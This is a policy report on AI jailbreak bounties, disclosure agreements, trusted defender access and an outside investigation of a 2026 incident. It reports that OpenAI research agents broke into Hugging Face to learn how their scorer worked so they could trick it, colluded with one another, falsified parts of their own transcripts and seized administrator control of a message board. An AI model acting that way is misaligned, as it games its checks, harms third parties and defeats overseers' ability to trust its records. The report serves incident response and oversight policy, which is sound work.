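The largest rewards are for ordinary software vulnerabilities. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI pays up to $30,000 for a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT, and more for an exceptional one. Most bounty programs exclude jailbreaks, and the paid ones that accept them are harder to enter.

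| Program | What it covers | Top reward | Who may enter | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Vulnerabilities in its software | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone | Since April 2023 |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, evasion of account bans | $7,500 | Anyone | Since March 2026 |
| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Permanent since July 2026 |
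| Anthropic weapons | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 in May 2025 | Accepted applicants | Short contests, then continuing |
| Anthropic cybersecurity | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Nothing | Anyone | Since summer 2026 |
| Google AI | Security and abuse problems in AI products | $20,000 at launch | Anyone | Since 2025 |

OpenAI (2026) created its safety bounty for flaws that can cause harm without being security vulnerabilities. It covers agents that attackers can hijack with planted text, and agent products that do something harmful by themselves. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500. A hijack has to work at least half the time to qualify, which excludes some serious ones. For example, planted text that hijacks 10% of the agents that read it would not qualify, but if 10,000 agents read it, the attacker would hijack about 1,000.

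OpenAI's biology bounty began as a series of contests. In OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), researchers had to find one prompt that would get a particular model to answer ten dangerous questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five but covered the model only in the company's desktop coding app. In July 2026, OpenAI made the program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It still covers very few models at a time. GPT-5.5 was dropped on July 27, so a jailbreak found in it after that date would earn nothing, even if many people were still using the model.

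In May 2025, Anthropic ran a short, invitation-only contest to test unreleased filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2025). It then moved the participants to a continuing program, which was also invitation-only. Anthropic has a separate bounty for security vulnerabilities that excludes jailbreaks, which people can report by email instead.

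Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI's bounty refers "model issues" to the email address that sent Barton-Cooper only an automatic reply.

### What the programs have found

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities in just under three years, about 12 a month.

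One report to OpenAI shows how well a bounty can work, though the details come from a blog commentary, *The part that actually feels alarming is not the bug bounty* (claudenews, 2026). Researchers using Claude found a way into OpenAI employees' accounts through two ordinary web flaws. They gained access less than 72 hours after the first discovery and reported the problem privately. OpenAI fixed it within 14 hours and paid them $6,500, which claudenews considered tiny for a route to a leading developer's internal code. OpenAI has since raised its rewards, and the midpoint of the range for medium to critical findings has more than quadrupled on average.

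Published results for jailbreaks are scarcer, and the fullest come from Anthropic's early contests. In 2024 Anthropic invited experienced researchers to attack a prototype of its filters. It later reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours trying without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack an improved version. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

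That averages about $15 an hour across all the participants, though nearly all of them earned nothing. A developer gets a lot of testing for its money and can repair its filters before criminals try the same attacks. But a contest that ends without a universal jailbreak shows only that the participants didn't find one in the time they had.

Companies other than the developer also run bounties. 0DIN, which pays for jailbreaks of many companies' models, said it already had 11 that worked on Claude Fable 5 when one made headlines in June 2026. 0DIN benefits from making models look weak, and its count doesn't measure how dangerous the jailbreaks were. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and that the reported ones were minor. Both statements can be true if all 11 were narrow.

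### The argument over nondisclosure agreements

Researchers must sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) to enter OpenAI's or Anthropic's program for weapons-related jailbreaks. According to the terms quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks, even "resolved ones", to outsiders without the company's consent.

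Developers have good reason to want secrecy. A prompt that gets weapons instructions out of a model is dangerous, and it may remain so after the developer blocks it, because it may also work on a competitor's model. In its 2025 contest, Anthropic also gave participants access to unreleased filters, which few companies would do without a promise of confidentiality.

The nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) cover far more than dangerous prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether participants may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on that developer's model, and they want an explicit exception for telling governments. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

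NDAs also deter some researchers. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 contest, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their findings. One was interested in the subject but said an NDA was "a lot to ask". People who stay out, or whom the developer turns down, have no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak, and many publish their findings on X instead. NDAs meant to stop dangerous prompts from spreading may therefore lead to some being published.

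Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and any other developer whose models have the same flaw. Although each additional recipient is another possible leak, this seems right, because a developer can hardly protect its users from a jailbreak it has never heard of. Under the current agreements, even warning a company that criminals were using the jailbreak on its model might be a breach.

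Anthropic's ordinary security bounty is less strict. Researchers still need the company's written confirmation before they publish, but they may report similar vulnerabilities to other organizations.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

The severity of a finding can determine both what the researcher earns and how fast the developer responds. In ordinary security, companies have a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Jailbreaks had nothing comparable until 2026, when Anthropic started drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft published by Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four things:

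- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores combine into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the scale understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

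Because capability gain depends on what other tools can do, the same jailbreak can become less serious over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it.

A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but a bounty based on the CJS level would pay researchers less for keeping their findings confidential. Anthropic's cybersecurity channel avoids this problem only because it doesn't pay researchers.

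The dispute over Fable 5 shows how much depends on the baseline. Moussouris reviewed the government's report on the jailbreak at Anthropic's request, without payment. In an interview with The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris said the model had refused to "review the code for security issues" but had complied when asked to "fix this code". Moussouris called this "the model working as intended". Officials had considered the behavior serious enough to restrict the model, but it would presumably be rated CJS-0, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same.

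Anthropic drafted the scale after that dispute, and the scale's most important measure favors Anthropic's side. The measure is still sensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But developers grade reports about their own models. The rule against lowering a result offers little protection when the developer also assigns the scores that produce it and decides what counts as an existing tool.

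Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to play down findings because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and says that even these developers dispute the severity of its findings, though they do listen.

Developers are sometimes right to contest a researcher's claim. When Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that other models had produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only publicly available information. Anthropic may well be right, but readers had to take its word for it.

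A developer can also be wrong about whether it has fixed something. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report based on an article in IEEE Spectrum, describes a researcher who found seven ways to jailbreak language models with colleagues at CERT. Two worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as "resolved". The researcher later retried one with the same prompts and says that it still worked, and that Anthropic did not answer emails about it.

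Anyone with the original prompts could check that claim in minutes, so an outside referee would need little time or money for cases like this one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and its published statistics would show how often it did.

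### The flood of AI-written reports

Bounties attract people who use AI to produce reports in bulk, often without checking whether the flaws are real. curl, a free tool for transferring data built into an enormous number of products, ended its bounty in January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. If checking a report takes half an hour, finding each real vulnerability takes at least 10 hours, up from a little over three.

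Large companies have the same problem. In July, Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub now has one public bounty and one private one. A private program can limit entry to people with a good record, but it may shut out a newcomer who has noticed something important.

Accurate reports can overwhelm people too. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, wrote that the projects' processes for handling reports were "bursting at the seams", and that trying to manage so many in private was causing accidents that broke embargoes. Anthropic says it has people review the vulnerability reports it sends to others and tries not to send more than the maintainers can absorb, but other senders are not obliged to do the same.

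A backlog grows quickly when reports arrive faster than staff can read them. Suppose a team can check 20 reports a day, in order of arrival, and starts receiving 30. After a month it has a backlog of 300, and a new report waits 15 days before anyone can tell whether it is urgent.

Developers have responded by asking for proof. Anthropic may close AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical, and it requires a working demonstration of every vulnerability. OpenAI pays extra for good reports and values a reliable demonstration because it helps engineers develop a fix. These are reasonable ways to filter out junk, but they could also filter out reports of a live incident. Someone whose server is being attacked by an unknown agent has logs and perhaps some strange text, but usually can't reproduce the attack.

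Developers should give people who report ongoing harm a separate queue, where logs and timestamps are enough evidence. Some people would misuse it to get reviewed sooner, but checking whether a company's own systems sent certain traffic at a certain time should take less work than reproducing a vulnerability.

### What bounties contribute to containment

Bounties help mainly by getting weaknesses reported and fixed before anyone exploits them. An agent can't use a flaw that the developer has already fixed. Each fix also leaves fewer ways to hijack an agent or get past a model's safeguards.

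Bug bounties contribute much less once an incident has started. A bounty usually pays only for the first report of a flaw. It doesn't pay anyone to stay available over a weekend, trace an agent's accounts or warn other victims. Researchers paid only for finding flaws have a strong incentive to move on to the next one after submitting a report.

One of Anthropic's arrangements is somewhat closer to incident response. Since May 2025 the company has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that people find on social media and other public sites. These jailbreaks are already circulating, so a quick report could limit how many people use them.

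The usual response times are also too slow for a live agent. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report to its security bounty within three business days. If OpenAI had made the same promise, and somebody had reported its agents on Thursday, July 9, the day they began attacking Hugging Face, the acknowledgment would have been due the following Tuesday, a day after the last of the agents' actions that Hugging Face recovered.

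The outsiders who dealt with the incidents of 2026 probably would not have earned a bounty. OpenAI's safety bounty covers its agent products, but OpenAI was training or testing the agents on the German wiki and at Hugging Face. The wiki's moderator was deleting pages and had no flaw to demonstrate.

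## Access to models and records during an incident

People responding to an attack by AI agents may have plenty of evidence but no quick way to make sense of it. Hugging Face had this problem with its logs of the July intrusion. To get through thousands of events in time to act on them, a responder needs an AI model that will analyze real attack code. Finding out why the agents attacked also requires transcripts of what they did and wrote, the model they ran on, and staff who can explain how they ran the test. Usually only the developer has these.

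### When safeguards block the defender

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and links between several alerts exposed the intrusion. Staff first tried to reconstruct what the agents had done using leading commercial models, but the requests contained large amounts of the attacker's commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face concluded that the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

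Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Within hours they had done work that would usually take days, including listing the credentials the agents had touched and separating real damage from decoys. Running the model in-house kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, and says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The advice is easiest to follow for companies that already own the hardware. Under Hugging Face's post, one reader asked whether smaller victims were "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that four small AI workstations could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this work, but a small company would still need to buy them in advance.

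METR, which OpenAI invited to study the attack, says the same kind of filter later hindered its team until OpenAI let the team use GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters. If researchers working in OpenAI's offices set off the filters, a victim with an ordinary account is likely to as well.

### Trusted access for defenders

Developers' main answer is trusted access, which lets vetted defenders or researchers use a model with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this access only after the attack and announced it on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

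Anthropic divides its program into three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organizations | Two weeks, but currently longer |
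| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | None |

An incident responder needs only Defense Access. Individual applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work, and confirms that it protects its accounts with measures such as multi-factor login.

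OpenAI's program, now called Daybreak Access, also checks government ID. Its terms for organizations allow incident response but not unauthorized work on live systems. If a participant breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the participant must cover the cost, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply.

Both programs mainly serve people defending their own systems, so they suit outside researchers poorly. Anthropic's approval covers independent bug hunting and coordinated disclosure. A security firm that wants to analyze a client's logs must first join the program and then apply for separate approval, which takes about a week. It is unclear how the rules apply to a volunteer helping a stranger. OpenAI likewise limits access to a participant's own staff and internal security work.

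A victim that uses trusted access also loses some of the privacy that Hugging Face gained by running its own model. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse. That is a reasonable condition for lifting safeguards, but the victim would hand over logs that may contain many working passwords. The victim should replace those passwords first, which it needs to do anyway.

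Either company can withdraw access at its own discretion. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. OpenAI has been stricter, at least with individuals. According to a support reply to an applicant in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the program did not allow retries or appeals.

### Whether approval could come in time

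Some applicants have been approved quickly. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) ran into Claude's safeguards one morning and was approved that afternoon. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes waiting a few days. Neither was dealing with an emergency, and two cases are too few to show how long approval usually takes.

In July, Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days. By early October it was aiming for seven, and it has since set the two-day target for Defense Access.

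Hugging Face cut the agents off on Monday, July 13. It hasn't named the models that blocked its queries, but if it had applied to Anthropic's program that day, an answer would have been due on July 15 under a two-business-day target and on July 22 under a seven-business-day target. The first date is the day before Hugging Face published its first account of the attack, and the second is the day after OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

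Neither would have helped during the attack, which moved much faster. After approval, an administrator still has to switch the access on for many accounts, and customers who use Anthropic's Mythos models through another company's cloud wait about five more business days. Approved users may still have some requests refused.

Defenders should therefore apply for access before an incident and keep a model of their own as a backup. Developers could give victims who haven't applied a few days of access, limited to reading and explaining logs, if they are existing customers and can prove they control the attacked systems. A criminal who had hijacked those systems might pass the same test, but help with reading logs is much less useful to an attacker than help with writing exploits.

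### What METR asked for and what it got

Trusted access helps a victim analyze its own records but doesn't give it access to the developer's records, which hold most of the evidence about why agents misbehaved. In late July, METR called on AI companies to track such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

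METR wanted investigators to establish what the agents did and how their reasoning changed. It also wanted them to trace the behavior to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes. It accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

On July 29 METR agreed to a narrower arrangement with OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, for six days at OpenAI's offices.

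| What METR had asked for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the activity |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct them | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers in some depth |
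| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | Outside the agreed scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it also meant nobody could test whether the model would repeat the behavior or do something worse.

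METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at list prices. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the team could not have read them in six days without this access to the models. Few outside groups could pay for this much use themselves.

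OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the team reviewed came from July 7 or later. The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in its call for investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the incident. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

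OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the team paraphrased others. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

### How the data grew

The team's access was originally planned for two days but lasted six. On the first visit, the team started with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI added about 200 more after the team asked for a broader set. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the team wanted to know how much that search had missed.

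The outside researchers tried to trace random messages from the agents' message board to the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for contact with the board, though the team already had some of them. This time the team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and probably identified the agent behind another six.

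Any outside investigator could use this test, because it doesn't rely on the company's word that the records are complete. But it needs separate evidence to check the records against, which the message board happened to provide.

The extra data changed the findings, because the team discovered only on its third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public might never have learned this.

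### What the investigators found

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. In July OpenAI said that their motive was to get the test's solutions. METR's most surprising finding was that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to generate a correct answer for any task.

The agents acted as though the automated scorer might read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer the wrong way. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the transcript check that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get around.

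This matters for containment as well as for the history of the attack. A responder who believed OpenAI's first explanation might have expected the agents to stop once they had the answers, or might have tried to stop them by deleting the solutions, but the agents would have continued in either case.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task but wanted to help the other agents. The team found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human.

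At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified output. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". All the examples the team found were small, obvious experiments, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones.

### Limits the investigators admit

The team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, though agents running the same model had carried out about 5% of the activity under investigation. The model made mistakes that the team took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

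METR saw no specific case of the model lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed one. A second model from a different developer would have been a useful check. OpenAI might not want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did.

Some records were missing or open to doubt. Container resets, which returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state, had erased parts of many transcripts. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the team had to estimate the times from clues such as an agent checking the clock. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it. The agents probably could have altered the messages, but METR thinks it unlikely that they did.

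These problems are easier to prevent than to repair. Developers should record each action and when it happened in a place that agents cannot write to, and should copy the evidence as soon as they suspect something is wrong.

### How independent the investigation was

METR has a good case for saying the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI showed outsiders unredacted records of its models behaving badly, confirmed that its first selection had left out most of the activity, and then supplied more records. METR published a finding that contradicted the company's first explanation. Platformer pointed out that the law did not require OpenAI to make this much detail public.

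METR also disclosed that, even though it refuses payment, its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it didn't want to discourage them from bringing in investigators after future incidents. It stands by its conclusions but says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, and readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

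The narrow scope was probably a bigger limitation than the editing. OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after an alert in June, and none of the questions in the agreement covered why. OpenAI described that period in its own technical report and hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR didn't see the report before publication and had no mandate to check it. Forlini noted that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. METR did report the general instructions, which told agents to use only one particular vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail.

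Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want investigators who don't need the AI company's consent. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. It can compel evidence, question employees and hire outside experts, and airlines have to preserve wreckage and records.

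They would limit these powers to protect developers. An investigation would start only after a clear trigger and cover only the incident that triggered it. A single agency would lead it, and the law would protect some confidential information.

Legal powers would fix the problem of scope. They would have let an investigator question the people on call in June and ask for tests of the main model in a sealed environment. But legal powers might not make investigations faster. METR was at work in OpenAI's offices nine days after the company identified its models as the likely culprits, whereas a company that objects to a demand for documents can spend months in court. Companies might also put less in writing if they expected an investigator to read it. A good arrangement would keep the quick, voluntary visit and let a public investigator follow up on whatever the company had placed off limits.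 That investigator would also need computing power and models without cyber filters, and should not have to borrow them from the company under investigation.

### Terms agreed before an incident

METR negotiated its terms while OpenAI was still dealing with the incident, which is a bad time to settle who may see what. A common standard would give evaluators a stronger starting point. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI systems, has one called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. For incidents, developers and investigators could also agree in advance on how soon a team may arrive, which records the company must preserve, and who settles disputes over redactions.

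Reuters (2026) reported that six members of the US House, from both parties, had proposed mandatory security audits for developers of the most powerful models, conducted by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. An audit might have caught the weaknesses that let the agents out, such as the password that OpenAI's research tasks shared. But it would not necessarily mean that outsiders were on site when an alert came in.

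Other proposals made in 2026 would place outside evaluators inside laboratories full time. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the June alert within hours and could have challenged the decision to let the test run. But an evaluator who works beside the same people every day may come to share their views, and a company that can end the posting has more influence over the evaluator than OpenAI had over METR. The evaluator would therefore need a contract that the company can't cancel over an unwelcome finding, and permission to warn people outside the company, such as the staff of a website the agents are attacking.

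## How organized outside help can be attacked or misused

A group set up to help with AI incidents would have information, access and influence that attackers want. Its members would see reports of unfixed flaws, and some would use models with the safeguards lifted. Victims would trust it with their logs. If developers and hosting companies took the group seriously, its request could get a system switched off. In security, a threat model lists assets like these, who might want each one, and how they could get it.

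An attacker could break into the group, join it under a false name or recruit a member. In the best-documented failures, though, most of the people responsible had legitimate access, and several meant no harm.

### Flaws that nobody has fixed

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products so they can have protections ready when the fixes come out.

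On March 13, 2012, Microsoft released a fix for a critical Windows flaw. Two days later, according to Wee (2012), a director at Microsoft, the company learned of public code that could knock unpatched computers offline. The code appeared to match what partners in the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) had received in confidence. Wee later announced in *MAPP Update* that one partner, Hangzhou DPTech, had broken its nondisclosure agreement and been removed from the program. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* describes the leaked material as demonstration code. Customers could already install the fix when the code became public.

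The evidence for a leak in 2025 is weaker. On July 7, hackers whom Microsoft identified as Chinese started breaking into its SharePoint servers, which organizations use to share documents. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from a Washington research institute, says Microsoft had sent MAPP partners information about the flaw three times between June 24 and July 7. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro also suspected a leak from the program, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*.

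FDD treats the leak as almost certain. The timing fits, but somebody had already discovered the flaw in May, so the hackers could have learned of it another way. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported in July that Microsoft was investigating the possible leak. A month later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported new restrictions, but no finding that a partner had leaked anything.

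The restrictions apply to companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to their governments, as China does. Such a company could pass on a flaw by obeying the law, so a nondisclosure agreement offers little protection. Microsoft now gives these partners only general information without demonstration code, six hours before a release. Other partners get 24 hours' notice if they are new and five days if they are experienced. Childs had said the first notice came two weeks before a release, so even the partners Microsoft trusts seem to have less time than before to build protections.

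In 2022, an employee of the bug bounty company HackerOne, whose job was to sort incoming reports, anonymously sent some of them to the same customers again, hoping to collect a second reward. The Stack reports that the employee had access from April 4 to June 23 and contacted seven customers. On June 22, one customer questioned whether two people had found the same flaw. HackerOne identified the likely culprit within 11 hours and cut off the employee's access within 24.

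HackerOne's ordinary background checks had not screened out the employee, according to TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats*. Tighter permissions would not have helped much either, because reading the reports was the employee's job. HackerOne responded by improving its logging, separating customers' data further and adding staff to watch for insider threats.

The scheme was discovered because it involved contacting the victims. An analyst quoted by TechTarget said that an employee who passed reports to attackers might have been harder to catch. This matters for AI because HackerOne now also receives reports of Claude Fable 5 jailbreaks.

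### Models with the safeguards lifted

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. About 50 organizations received it for defensive work. Members of a private Discord channel devoted to unreleased models started using it the same day.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* explains that the users guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Someone working for one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have helped. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the guess drew on information hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The users reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not attack anyone. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of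 access beyond the contractor's systems.

Bloomberg reported the story two weeks later, when the group was still using the model. Checking the identities of approved users would not have prevented this, because the contractor already had legitimate access. Giving each person a credential that worked only on their own device and expired within hours would have been more useful. The contractor or Anthropic also needed to monitor for unusual use. An address that outsiders can guess should never be enough to reach a restricted model.

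Defenders who run an open-weight model themselves, as Hugging Face did, don't need a developer's approval, but attackers could take over the model. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that attackers have built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. A victim setting up a model in a hurry could easily leave it open to the internet while it processes logs full of passwords.

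### How many people to let in

David Lindner, a security chief at another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Mythos leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Even if each of 2,000 people had only a 0.1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − (1 − 0.001)^2000, or about 86%.

Suppose each member of a response group has a 1% chance of leaking in each incident. A group of 10 then has a 9.6% chance of at least one leak in an incident, and a group of 100 has a 63% chance. More incidents raise the risk in the same way as more members, so a group of 10 that handles ten incidents also has a 63% chance of at least one leak.

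Larger groups are more likely to include somebody who can help. The table's last column assumes each member has a 5% chance of being awake and knowing the right person at, say, a particular hosting company. Both percentages are only illustrations.

| Members | Chance that somebody leaks | Chance that somebody can help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
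| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | More than 99% |

Growing a group from 10 members to 30 raises the chance of finding help by 38 percentage points and the chance of a leak by 16. Growing it from 50 to 100 raises the chance of finding help by only 7 points and the chance of a leak by 24. The Conficker Working Group had at least 300 people on its main list, so many that another member was unlikely to add a missing contact. But it needed registries around the world to block domain names, and a small group could not have done that for them.

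A larger group can also protect more people. Microsoft (2009) reported that MAPP had 47 partners, whose customer numbers ranged from tens of thousands for a small specialist to hundreds of millions for a mass-market company. Excluding one of the largest partners would have left many computers without early protection.

Real leaks are not independent, so a smaller group isn't always safer. Suppose ten members all work under the same reporting law, and there is a 1% chance that their government uses it to demand the group's files. Either all ten hand them over or none do, so the chance of a leak is 1%, rather than the 9.6% it would be if each member had an independent 1% risk. Removing nine of the ten wouldn't reduce it. Similarly, an intruder who gets into the archive of a shared mailing list can read everything, however few people subscribe.

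The risk also varies between members. Imagine that 95 members of a group of 100 would never leak and the other five each have a 20% chance. The average is still 1%, and the chance of a leak is 67%. Cutting the group to 50 at random would leave two or three of the risky members, while removing those five would eliminate the risk. Nobody can identify them for certain, but a legal duty to report or a record of broken agreements is a reasonable clue. Microsoft already considers both when setting notice periods.

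### The power to stop a system

A stop mechanism that outsiders can trigger is a target. Someone could disable a hospital's AI scheduling system by sending the hosting company a report convincing enough to get the system suspended, without having to break into it. A company could do the same to a competitor on the day of a product launch.

A report of AI misbehavior might rest on invented logs, which a language model can easily write. It might also be accurate but misleading. An attacker could plant text that gets the target's agent to do something alarming, then report what the agent did. Anyone who checked the agent's records would find the report true.

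Stopping a system on bad or incomplete information can do a lot of damage even when nobody is lying. In 2014 Microsoft wanted to cut off criminals using No-IP, a service that gives people a fixed name for a device whose internet address keeps changing. Krebs on Security (2014) reports that a court let Microsoft take control of 23 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft was supposed to block about 18,400 names under those domains and let the rest of the traffic through.

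Microsoft took over the domains on June 30, but its servers couldn't handle the traffic. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* reports that nearly 5 million names stopped working and that 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable. That is about 270 other names for every one Microsoft meant to block. According to the digital rights group EFF, 99.6% of those locked out were legitimate.

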